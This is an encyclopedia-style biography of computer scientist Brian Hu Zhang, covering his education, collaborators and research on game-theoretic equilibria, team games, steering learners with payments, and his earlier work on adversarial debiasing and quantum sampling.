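# Brian Hu Zhang: education, career and research in computational game theory

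## Career from Stanford to MIT

Brian Hu Zhang is a computer scientist working on computational game theory, the search for algorithms that compute how players with their own interests should act. Most of his papers concern games in which players move in sequence and each knows something the others do not, as in poker. He studied at Stanford University and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Tuomas Sandholm. In May 2026 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Before working on games, he worked on quantum computing and, with two Google researchers, on bias in machine learning.

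Using Zhang's middle name helps distinguish him from a Brian E. Zhang who has also been at Carnegie Mellon. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 23 conference papers under "Brian Hu Zhang" up to early February 2026. They match the list on his homepage, except that dblp lacks a 2016 physics paper.

### Stanford and Carnegie Mellon

Zhang's homepage, as saved in May 2026, lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science from Stanford and an honors thesis with Gregory Valiant. He also published with Valiant on the robustness of machine learning. His Stanford teaching entries run from 2016 to 2019, which helps date his time there.

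He probably started at Carnegie Mellon in autumn 2019. In his speaker biography for a 2024 conference talk, on Underline's page *Brian Zhang*, he described himself as a fifth-year PhD student. If his fifth year began in autumn 2023, his first began in autumn 2019.

Sandholm was already well known for his work on poker. He and his student Noam Brown had built Libratus, a program that beat four top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em over 20 days of play (Spice, 2017, *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*). Zhang immediately began working on the same family of problems. His first four conference papers with Sandholm, from 2020 and 2021, have no other author. During his doctorate he wrote one paper outside game theory, with Pravesh Kothari and Peter Manohar in 2022, on estimating the mean and spread of data when an adversary has corrupted some of it.

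He was also the first to hold Carnegie Mellon's Hans J. Berliner Graduate Fellowship in AI, which goes to one student a year. Zhang mentions it in the profile he wrote for *EC PROFILES* (Gkatzelis and Hartline, 2024), a collection that introduces job candidates in economics and computation. In 2024 he co-taught Computational Game Solving at Carnegie Mellon.

### The thesis

On August 23, 2024, Zhang submitted his thesis proposal, *New Solution Concepts, Algorithms, and Applications for Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, 2024), a draft of more than 150 pages that already contained most of his doctoral work. Sandholm chaired the committee of five. The other members were Vincent Conitzer and J. Zico Kolter, also from Carnegie Mellon, Kevin Leyton-Brown from the University of British Columbia, and Roger Myerson from the University of Chicago. Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work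 on mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. Mechanism design takes up about a quarter of the proposal.

The draft has four parts:

- Part I is about adversarial team games, in which two teams with opposed interests compete and teammates may hold different information; it includes games such as Avalon, where players do not know who is on which side.
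- In Part II Zhang treats the design of rules, of information and of recommendations as one problem, and reduces it to solving a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.
- Part III deals with players who learn from repeated play, and with an outside party who pays them so that they settle on an equilibrium it has chosen.
- Part IV extends subgame solving, which means computing a better strategy during play for the part of the game now reached, and applies it to Fog of War chess, a variant in which each side sees only its own pieces and the squares they can move to.

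Zhang also described four plans for future work. He wanted to build a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, which he then called dark chess, and to determine how hard it is to compute correlated equilibria in sequential games. He planned to develop a new equilibrium concept for players who communicate and to find more applications of mechanism design, such as auctions where bidders have limited budgets. The chess plan led to a paper with Sandholm in June 2025, and the question about correlated equilibria led into his work at MIT. The Berliner fellowship, the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, the Army Research Office and the National Institutes of Health helped fund the research.

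The finished thesis has a slightly different title, which begins *New Solution Concepts and Algorithms for Equilibrium Computation and Learning* and ends by extending the subject beyond extensive-form games. Zhang expected to complete the thesis in 2025, and it was in that year's round of the artificial intelligence dissertation award given jointly by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and ACM SIGAI, the Association for Computing Machinery's artificial intelligence group. Neither society gives the date of his defence.

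Zhang, Sarah Alyami and Thom Badings received the three honorable mentions in that round, and Akari Asai of the University of Washington and Noah Golowich of MIT shared the award. Zhang's homepage also lists an honorable mention for the dissertation award of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science and the university's nomination of his thesis for the ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award, which covers all of computer science. That page is the only source here for either, and it gives no year for the nomination. The ACM's 2025 award went to Allen Liu for an MIT thesis on quantum systems, according to NYU's *Allen Liu Receives 2025 ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award* (2026).

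### MIT and the people he works with

In May 2026, Zhang described himself as a postdoc at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, working with Constantinos Daskalakis and Gabriele Farina, and said he was on the academic job market.

The move kept him among people he knew. Sandholm had chaired the committee for Farina's Carnegie Mellon thesis (Farina, 2023), which also included Conitzer and Daskalakis, and Farina later shared the 2023 AAAI and ACM SIGAI award. In June 2024, while Zhang was still a student, he, Daskalakis, Farina, Golowich and Sandholm posted a paper on the limits of learning in sequential games. The same five wrote two more papers with Ioannis Anagnostides in 2026, the first in May and the second, *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), in October. The reference list of *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026)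 credits both to all six.

Zhang's homepage had 35 publication entries in May 2026. For each of five colleagues, the table shows how many of these they co-wrote with him and the year of their first joint conference paper in dblp.

| Coauthor | Entries (of 35) | First joint conference paper | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuomas Sandholm | 31 | 2020 | Professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon; Zhang's doctoral adviser |
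| Gabriele Farina | 14 | 2022 | Former student of Sandholm; assistant professor at MIT |
| Ioannis Anagnostides | 11 | 2023 | PhD student in Sandholm's group |
| Vincent Conitzer | 8 | 2023 | Carnegie Mellon computer scientist; member of Zhang's thesis committee |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 2 | 2024 | Coauthor, with Conitzer, of papers on forgetful players and on symmetric games |

The positions given for Farina and Anagnostides come from *Team members*, an undated list of Sandholm's group. The totals are slightly higher than the number of separate projects because some entries extend others. For example, a paper on optimal correlated equilibria appears as both a 2022 conference paper and a longer version that a journal accepted in 2024. These five are not strictly Zhang's most frequent coauthors, since Emanuel Tewolde, first author of both papers with Oesterheld, shares six works with Zhang in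 dblp.

Sandholm, Zhang's adviser, is a coauthor on all but four of the entries. Those four are the physics paper, the two early machine-learning papers and the one on corrupted data, so Zhang has published nothing on game theory without him. That makes it hard for an outsider to separate their contributions, though author order helps in part. Zhang is listed first on 18 of the 23 conference papers in dblp, although he marks several of those as equal contributions. Eight of the 23 are by Zhang and Sandholm alone.

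### Games, equilibria and regret

In *Beyond Equilibrium Learning*, Jin writes rock-paper-scissors as a table of payoffs in which the winner of a round gains 1, the loser loses 1 and a tie gives both players 0. Game theorists call a game written this way a normal-form game.

An extensive-form game is a tree of successive moves, and it may include chance events, such as the deal of cards, and hidden information. Rock-paper-scissors can be described this way. Ann writes her choice on a slip of paper and lays it face down, and then Bob announces his. Ann has three possible moves and Bob has three replies to each, so the tree has nine endings. Bob could win every round if the slip were face up, but because he can't see it, he can't tell which of three positions he is in and must play the same way in all three. A game like this has imperfect information, meaning that a player must move without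 knowing everything that has happened.

Jin notes that one can always turn such a tree back into a table by treating each complete plan for the sequential game as a single action. But the table can be very large, because a plan has to fix an action at every point where the player might have to move. With 20 such points and two actions at each, one player has 2^20, or 1,048,576, plans. Much of the research on extensive-form games, including Zhang's, consists of ways to avoid writing out that table.

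Burch (2017) points out in *Time and Space* that two-player games count as technically easy with or without hidden information, because algorithms can solve them in polynomial time and memory. Games with hidden information are still harder, and the difference matters when a game is extremely large.

Solving a game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, Ann and Bob each play every option a third of the time. If Ann instead plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, Bob can play paper in every round. He then wins half of the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4 per round.

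If the rules change so that each player loses 2 in a tie, random play is still a Nash equilibrium, but a third of the rounds end in a tie and both players lose 2/3 a round on average. A mediator, here an outside party who recommends actions, can improve this result by picking one of the six outcomes without a tie at random and privately telling each player what to play. If it tells Ann to play rock, she can infer that Bob was told to play paper or scissors, with equal probability. Rock therefore earns her 0 on average, scissors (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2, and paper (−2 − 1)/2 = −3/2, so she should follow the recommendation. The same reasoning holds for Bob and for every other recommendation, and both players now average 0 instead of −2/3.

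This scheme is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a private recommendation and does best to follow it if the others follow theirs. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in the 1970s. In a sequential game, the mediator can give each player a whole plan at the start or reveal each recommendation only when the player has to move. Choices like this lead to different equilibrium concepts.

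A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by playing differently in the past. Under the ordinary rules of rock-paper-scissors, if Ann plays rock for ten rounds while Bob plays rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, she wins two rounds and loses three, for a total of −1. If she had always played paper, she would have won five and lost two, for a total of 3. Her regret is 4, or 0.4 per round. A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret falls to zero as a game is repeated.

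The comparison with one fixed alternative is the weakest test. When all players pass it, their average play converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, according to Farina's MIT course slides. In these equilibria, a player has to decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. A correlated equilibrium also requires that Ann could not have gained from a rule like "whenever I played rock, play paper instead". Game theorists call the gain from the best such rule swap regret. In a sequential game, the rules act on whole plans, of which there may be millions, so researchers often use a smaller set of rules that an algorithm can handle, which gives a weaker guarantee.

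In their May 2026 paper, *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Zhang and his five coauthors proved that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where each player picks a point from a region with flat sides. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Correlated equilibria have generally been considered easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and they are in normal-form games, where linear programming finds one in polynomial time. The result does not by itself show that the problem is hard in extensive-form games, which are a special case of polytope games. The six also found an efficient way to approximate weaker equilibria, in which players consider only a limited set of deviations, for a class of games even broader than polytope games.

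## Early research at Stanford and with Google

Before his doctorate, Zhang wrote three papers, on bias in machine learning, features of data that resist tampering, and quantum computers. In 2025, researchers were still comparing new methods with the one from the bias paper.

### Zhang's connection with Google

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) lists Zhang at Stanford and both his coauthors at Google. The paper has no acknowledgements that might explain how the three came to work together. Margaret Mitchell was at Google Brain in 2019. Blake Lemoine became widely known in 2022 for claiming that Google's chatbot LaMDA appeared to be conscious (Michigan Public, *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'...*, 2022).

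It is unclear whether Zhang ever held a post at Google. His homepage mentions none. Google Research's publications site lists the paper under Lemoine, Zhang and Mitchell (2018) without giving their roles. A slide in *Bias and Fairness in NLP* (Mitchell, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2019) includes a Brian Zhang among about 20 names, also without a role. He may have been an intern, or a student working with Lemoine and Mitchell from Stanford, but none of these sources confirms either.

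### How adversarial debiasing works

Suppose a model has to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, without treating men and women differently. Deleting the column for sex isn't enough, because other columns, such as occupation and marital status, carry some of the same information. Zhang and colleagues instead train two models together. The predictor takes a person's data and outputs a probability of high income. The adversary takes that output and predicts the person's sex, the protected attribute. Each training step changes the adversary's weights (its adjustable numbers) to reduce the adversary's error, and changes the predictor's weights to reduce the predictor's error while increasing the adversary's.

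Let g be the gradient of the predictor's error, meaning the change in the predictor's weights that raises this error fastest. Let h be the gradient of the adversary's error with respect to the same weights. The predictor's weights then move in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h(g) − αh

where proj_h(g) is the part of g that lies along h, and α sets how strongly training pushes against the adversary. The last term raises the adversary's error. The projection term is needed because a change that improves the income prediction can also make sex easier to predict, and this can outweigh the push from αh.

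For example, if a predictor has two weights, with g = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and α = 1, the expression without the projection term is (2, 4), so the weights move by a small multiple of (−2, −4). This lowers the first weight and with it the adversary's error, which the designers want to raise. The projection of g on h is (3, 0). Subtracting it as well gives (−1, 4), so the weights move by a small multiple of (1, −4). The adversary's error then rises, and the predictor's error still falls, since 3 × 1 − 4 × 4 = −13.

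The adversary's input depends on which definition of fairness the designers choose. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, so the model must predict a high income for the same share of women as of men. Under this definition, the adversary receives only the prediction.

Equality of odds means that the prediction is independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. Among people who earn more than $50,000, the model must miss the same share of women as of men, and among those who earn less, it must wrongly classify the same share of each sex as high earners. The adversary must therefore also receive the true income bracket. It can then learn from the bracket alone that high earners in the data are more often men, and training penalizes the predictor only for revealing more about sex than the bracket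 does. Equality of odds and demographic parity generally conflict.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method enforces the chosen definition under certain conditions. For demographic parity, if the prediction carried any information about sex, the best possible adversary could use it to do better than guessing from the overall proportions of men and women. So if that adversary does no better, the prediction must be independent of sex. Their proof that training ends in such a state assumes that both models converge and that the adversary's error is convex in its own weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that most uses of neural networks don't meet these assumptions.

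### Tests on incomes and word analogies

Zhang and colleagues began with artificial data in which people belong to group 0 or group 1. The model receives the group, r, and a noisy measurement, u, which averages 1 point higher in group 1. An ordinary model produced a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r. With an adversary enforcing demographic parity, the score became roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The second model subtracted group 1's advantage from the measurement, which required access to r.

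They then applied equality of odds to the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records. The table gives results for the 16,281 people in the test set. The last row is calculated from the counts in the paper.

| | Women, without debiasing | Women, with | Men, without debiasing | Men, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower earners wrongly classified as high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
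| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| All people classified as high earners | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

Both gaps in error rates shrank to about one percentage point or less, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But much of the improvement came from making more mistakes about whichever group had the lower error rate. The debiased model wrongly classified 313 women as high earners, up from 120, and missed 1,416 high-earning men, up from 1,194. Its predictions were still far from demographic parity, as expected, since 30% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners.

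Neither remaining gap was statistically significant, but the test set had only 590 high-earning women, so a real gap of three or four points in the share of high earners missed could have gone undetected. An earlier adversarial method by Beutel and colleagues left larger gaps, of about 15 and 7 points, but missed far fewer high earners.

Training at first got stuck, often producing models closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by gradually increasing α and reducing the predictor's step size. They called adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", because the wrong settings quickly make it diverge. They also left open whether more complex predictors need more complex adversaries.

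Their other experiment used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. To complete "man is to woman as he is to ...", a program computes woman + he − man and looks for the nearest word. Zhang and colleagues estimated a "gender direction" from ten pairs of male and female words. Their predictor learned a vector and removed the part of each answer that lay along it. The adversary used the answer to predict the correct word's position along the gender direction.

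Before debiasing, the top completions for "he is to she as doctor is to ..." were nurse, nanny, fiancée and maid. Afterwards they were nurse, obstetrician, pediatrician and dentist. Zhang and colleagues explain that nurse stayed first because it was the nearest word to doctor in these embeddings. They list completions for no other analogy and give no accuracy score for the whole set of analogies.

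The dot product of w with the gender direction rose from 0.08 to 0.55. For two vectors of length 1, a dot product of 1 means they point the same way. The removal was therefore partial, and if the gender direction has length 1, a vector along it keeps about 70% of its gender component (1 − 0.55²).

A more basic objection to this experiment comes from Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that removing a single gender direction mostly hides bias, because words with similar stereotypes remain close together. They tested two other debiasing methods on the 1,000 words that had been most biased, using an algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters still matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time for one method and 85.6% for the other, compared with almost 100% before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg expected similar results for Zhang's method, which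 relies on the same definition of bias, but did not test it.

### Adversarial debiasing in later research

*Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters*, an April 2018 Google post by Packer, Halpern, Mitchell and colleagues, named adversarial debiasing as one option for developers who want to reduce bias while training a classifier. The method has since become a common baseline. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) compares it with six other methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. *FML-bench* (2025), a test of AI systems that do research, uses it as a starting point for those systems to improve on.

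Adversarial debiasing can do badly as a baseline. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares it with a new method on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. Adversarial debiasing had an accuracy of 81.6% and a demographic parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5, compared with 83.0% and 2.1 ± 0.9 for the new method. The comparison comes from the new method's developers, and results for adversarial debiasing depend heavily on tuning. Still, the wide variation in its parity gap fits the instability that Zhang and colleagues had reported.

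### Features that resist small changes

Zhang co-wrote *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) with Shivam Garg, Vatsal Sharan and Gregory Valiant, his thesis adviser at Stanford. Zhang and Sharan are marked as equal contributors. A tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Rather than classification, the paper addresses the easier problem of finding a feature, a number computed for each data point, that such changes barely affect. The feature must also vary across the data, because otherwise a constant would qualify.

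They turn the data into a graph, connecting two points if they are at most a threshold distance T apart. They then assign each point a number, minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the numbers of connected points. The numbers must average 0 and their squares must add up to 1, so the points can't all get the same number. The solution is the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are connected, and the minimum sum is the second eigenvalue, λ₂. Later eigenvectors provide further features.

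Suppose four points form two pairs, and an attacker can move each point by up to ε. The points in a pair are at most 4ε apart, and points from different pairs are at least 10ε apart. With T = 6ε, only the points within each pair are connected, and the feature is 1/2 for one pair and −1/2 for the other. The attacker can change any distance by at most 2ε, which is too little to add or remove a connection, so the feature does not change.

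For less tidy data, Garg and colleagues compare the graphs with thresholds T + 2ε and T − 2ε, whose eigenvalues carry a plus or a minus sign below. They prove that the attacker can change the whole list of feature values, apart from a possible reversal of every sign, by at most

2√2 × √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻))

This is small when λ₂ hardly depends on the exact threshold and the third eigenvalue is much larger than the second.

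*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also proves a partial converse. If any robust feature exists for a dataset, the paper's construction gives one too, though only against changes a sixth as large and with a weaker guarantee that depends on the graph. In many practical settings, a meaningful bound would need an extremely large dataset, so the paper describes the result as mainly of theoretical interest. One NIPS reviewer likewise called some of the lower bounds vacuous at realistic scale, but praised the link to graph theory as original.

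The method works very well on one artificial problem, telling apart points on two concentric spheres. Earlier researchers had found it extremely hard to train robust neural networks for this task. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. A distance threshold slightly above √2 therefore connects the points on an inner sphere of radius 1 and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. Garg and colleagues prove that this separates nearly all points correctly, even under attack.

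The evidence is weaker on real data. They computed 20 features for each of 11,000 images of handwritten digits and trained a simple linear classifier on them. One version did better than a neural network trained to resist attacks when the changes to the images were large enough. But they had designed those changes against the neural network and reused them on their own classifier, because attacking it directly would have taken too much computation. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might do more damage and call the experiments a proof of concept. Their bound had a correlation of 0.52 with the errors of neural networks under attack across the 45 pairs of digits, after they removed one outlier. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it requires the distance between every two images, or about 60 million distances here.

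### Quantum sampling

Zhang's homepage dates his physics paper to 2016, although *Scientific Reports* published it in 2017. The paper is about quantum annealers, which use gradually fading quantum fluctuations to search for the best solution to a problem. When several solutions are equally good, an annealer may find some much more often than others. In *Advantages of Unfair Quantum Ground-State Sampling*, Zhang, Wagenbreth and colleagues (2017) studied this on about 1,900 problems with 504 variables each, for which they already knew every best solution. Simulated annealing, an ordinary algorithm, favored significantly different solutions from a standard ideal quantum annealer on 67% of the problems, and from a real D-Wave Two machine on 93%. Such differences could help someone who needs to find every solution, such as every bug in a program. Drawing half the samples from the ideal annealer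 cut the median bias from 0.10 to 0.075, where 0 means that all solutions are equally likely. Using the real machine instead left it at 0.10, and the team could not tell whether quantum effects, heat or control errors made that machine find some solutions more often. *Unfair Sampling of Quantum Annealing in Weighted Graph Bipartitioning Problems* (2026) reports that, in short runs, a setting that made sampling more even also made the annealer less likely to find a best solution.

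## Theorems on teams, payments and forgetful players

In his thesis proposal, Zhang argues that any agent, human or artificial, needs sound game theory to deal with others who have their own incentives, and may otherwise act "suboptimally or even unsafely". The abstract mentions machine-learning safety as one application of the field, but the introduction is about equilibria and algorithms rather than AI risk.

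The standard methods for solving sequential games assume that each player acts alone and remembers everything it has seen. Several of Zhang's theorems deal with games where this isn't true.

### Teams that can't talk during play

In one example from the proposal (names added), Ann and Bob play against Carol. Ann sees the result of a coin toss and announces "heads" or "tails" to the other two, truthfully or not. Bob and Carol then guess the result without hearing each other. Ann and Bob win 1 if Bob is right and Carol is wrong, and otherwise lose 1.

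Carol learns as much from Ann's announcement as Bob does. Without a shared secret, the team can do no better than have Bob guess at random. He is then right half the time and Carol is wrong in half of those cases, so the team wins a quarter of the games and averages 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. But suppose Ann and Bob secretly toss a coin before the game and agree that Ann will tell the truth if it lands heads and lie if it lands tails. Bob can now always work out the answer, while Carol learns nothing and is wrong half the time, so the team's average rises to 0.

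Since Ann and Bob want the same thing, one can treat them as a single player who sees the coin when moving as Ann but has forgotten the result when moving as Bob. Such a player has imperfect recall. If a player never forgets anything, a set of linear equations about as large as the game tree describes all of its strategies, and algorithms can use those equations instead of listing every complete plan. Koller and Megiddo's work from 1992 implies that teams in general have no such compact description unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

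In *Team Belief DAG* (2022), Zhang, Farina and Sandholm get around this by building a larger structure, similar to a game tree, for a player who remembers everything. This player is like a coach who knows only what all the teammates know in common. The coach can't see their private cards and so tells the teammate whose turn it is what to do for each card that teammate might hold.

Suppose Ann and Bob are a team in a three-player poker game with a three-card deck, and each player holds one card. The coach starts with six possibilities for the team's two cards. It instructs Ann to bet with the king and check with anything else. If she checks, the two possibilities in which she holds the king are ruled out, and the remaining four form a belief. More exactly, a belief is a smallest set of positions such that, given the team's plan so far, all the teammates know the game is in that set, know that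 the others know it, and so on. The teammates don't need to talk to the coach during play, because they agree on its whole plan beforehand and each follows it in their head.

The coach's best next move depends only on the current belief, not on how the team got there. Zhang and colleagues therefore merge all the branches that lead to the same belief. The result is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is like a tree except that branches can rejoin. They prove that the DAG gives the team the same strategies as the original game. A regret-minimizing algorithm can run on it, and each iteration takes time proportional to the number of edges.

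The size of the graph is O*((b + 1)^k), where O* hides factors that are polynomial in the size of the game. The largest number of moves available at any position is b. The exponent k, a measure of how differently the teammates are informed, is the number of states of private knowledge they could be in at the same publicly known point of the game, excluding any that a later state already implies. If a team has n players and each could hold any of t private hands, k is nt. Each state has b + 1 options because the plan so far has either ruled it out or must assign it one of b moves.

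The table shows this for Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker in which each player gets one card and has two options at each turn. Two players form a team against a third. The times are for finding a solution accurate to within 0.01% of the range of payoffs. The earlier method uses integer programming.

| Cards in the deck | k | 3^k | Edges in the team's DAG | Time with the DAG | Time with the earlier method |
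|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6,561 | 6,711 | under 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| 6 | 12 | 531,441 | 336,944 | 0.12 s | 0.14 s |
| 8 | 16 | about 43 million | about 15.6 million | 32 s | 0.32 s |
| 12 | 24 | about 282 billion | out of memory | – | 1.4 s |

The DAG does much better when a game is large but the teammates have little private information. In one version of Leduc poker, with 775,148 possible endings and k = 4, it took 25 seconds, while the earlier method had not finished after six hours. These times exclude building the graph, which according to the proposal took another 18 seconds for that game and 66 seconds for eight-card Kuhn poker.

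### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Zhang's claim that this bound is close to the best possible relied partly on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm for it needs time at least 2^(cn), for some constant c above 0. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by an internal Claude model.

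The claim that k has to stay in the exponent has lost its support. The argument for it turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a team game with k = n and a constant b. An algorithm for team games whose exponent grew more slowly than k would therefore solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allowed. Since 3-SAT can be solved that fast, the argument no longer rules out such an algorithm.

This doesn't give a faster algorithm for team games, because the argument turns formulas into games. Using the new algorithm would require turning games into formulas without adding too many variables. Computational Complexity makes the same point about other problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, which takes too many variables to express as 3-SAT for the new algorithm to help. The consequences of the hypothesis could still be true even though the hypothesis failed.

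The proposal also uses the hypothesis to argue, similarly, that the running time for computing two kinds of optimal correlated equilibria must depend on the game's depth as well as on b and k. That argument no longer works as stated, though it might work with a weaker assumption.

Zhang's result that b can't be dropped from the bound already uses such an assumption, known as FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, the assumption is that no algorithm for finding k points in a network that are all connected to each other can confine the extra time needed for larger k to a factor that depends on k alone. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], so the assumption has lost one argument in its favor, but it could still be true when the stronger hypothesis is false.

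The completeness results need neither assumption. They concern the problem of deciding whether a team can guarantee itself a given average payoff:

- Against a single opponent who forgets nothing, the problem is NP-complete, whether or not the teammates can share a secret coin toss.
- Between two teams that can each share one, it is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. Problems in this class can be solved in polynomial time with the help of a device that instantly answers NP questions.
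- Between two teams that can't, it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which is thought to be harder still. Here one has to find a strategy that holds up against every reply, and even checking a proposed strategy may require the device.

These results establish exactly how hard each problem is relative to others of known difficulty, and the proofs remain valid. If P equaled NP, we could infer little from them about practical difficulty, but whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

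The refutation also makes no difference to anyone solving games today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Steering learners with payments

Players with separate goals can all learn well and still end up in an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023), Zhang and coauthors including Farina, Anagnostides, Conitzer and Sandholm ask whether a mediator can prevent this by paying the players.

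In a stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. Hunting hare always earns 3. Hunting stag earns 4 if both players do it and 0 otherwise. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Stag is the better choice only if the other player hunts stag more than three quarters of the time, so players who start cautious will usually learn to hunt hare.

Now suppose the mediator promises 3.1 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hare always earns 3, while stag now earns 3.1 if the other player hunts hare and 4 if the other player hunts stag. Because stag is always better by at least 0.1, a player who hunts hare in a share s of the rounds has an average regret of at least 0.1s. A no-regret learner must therefore stop hunting hare almost entirely. Once both players hunt stag, the mediator pays nothing.

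If each player's average regret after T rounds is at most 1/√T, then after 10,000 rounds it is at most 0.01, and each player has hunted hare in at most 10% of the rounds. The mediator has paid someone in at most 20% of the rounds and has paid at most 6,200 in total. After a million rounds, these limits are 1%, 2% and 62,000. The game is a hundred times longer but the maximum total payment is only ten times higher, and the average payment per round approaches zero as the game continues.

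A fixed total budget isn't enough, however. A mediator with 300 to spend can make fewer than 100 payments of more than 3 to a lone stag hunter. One player could take each such offer while the other keeps hunting hare, and both could hunt hare for good once the money runs out. If the size of any single offer is limited, the total regret from those early rounds is limited too, and its average over the whole game approaches zero as the game gets longer. The players therefore count as no-regret learners even though the mediator has failed. Zhang and colleagues prove that every fixed budget fails in this way if the game goes on long enough.

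Some equilibria are harder to reach than this one because a player is indifferent between the target action and another. The mediator must then pay a small bonus, α, for the target action, even after the players have settled down. With average regret of 1/√T, players can stray from the target in a share of rounds of about 1/(α√T). A larger bonus makes them stray less but costs more. Setting α to T^(−1/4) makes both the bonus and this share of rounds shrink at the theorem's rate, T^(−1/4).

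In sequential games, the rate is the same if the mediator sees each player's whole strategy, including what they would have done in situations that never came up. If it sees only the moves players actually make, steering is impossible in general with a fixed limit on the payment per round, because the mediator may have no way to make the target strategy best in every case without also paying for it at equilibrium. Steering becomes possible again if the largest payment can grow with the number of rounds, but the rate slows to T^(−1/8). Ignoring constants that depend on the game, that is 0.1 after 100 million rounds instead of 0.01.

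So far the target has been an equilibrium without randomness. To reach other equilibria, the mediator may also have to recommend actions, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. It can then steer players to a broad class of correlated equilibria.

The main strength of the theorems is that they assume very little about how players learn, though they do require players to have vanishing regret once payments are included. A player who turns down good offers in the hope of better ones later may not meet this condition, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. The basic method also requires the mediator to know the game, including what each player wants.

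Zhang, Lin, Chen and Sandholm removed that last requirement for normal-form games in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025). Their mediator starts without knowing the payoffs and learns them from how players respond to payments. In the stag hunt, for instance, it could learn what a hare is worth from how much it must offer a lone stag hunter. This is hard because a no-regret learner doesn't have to respond sensibly in any particular round. Zhang and his coauthors treat the task as a zero-sum game between the mediator and the players, in which the mediator chooses the payment rule. The mediator can learn the payoffs to a given precision in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game, and then use them to steer the players.

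Two papers build on the idea of a mediator. One, from 2023, contains the reduction to zero-sum games described in Part II of Zhang's proposal. With this reduction, auction designers can use general game-solving methods such as deep reinforcement learning. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) extends correlated equilibrium beyond games by requiring a random solution to meet certain conditions only on average, which makes a large class of hard problems solvable in polynomial time.

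### Players who forget

The team belief DAG works only if players always know how many moves have been made. The driver in the absentminded driver problem, which Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997, doesn't know this. He passes two identical exits on the way home and can't remember at the second whether he has already passed the first. Taking the first exit earns 0, taking the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1.

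Since the exits look the same, the driver can't plan to treat them differently. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. But he can do better by choosing at random each time. If he continues with probability p, he takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so on average he earns

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If he instead tossed a coin once before setting off, to choose between always exiting and always continuing, he could earn at most 1. The driver needs a new coin toss at each exit, unlike Ann and Bob, who needed one shared toss before the game.

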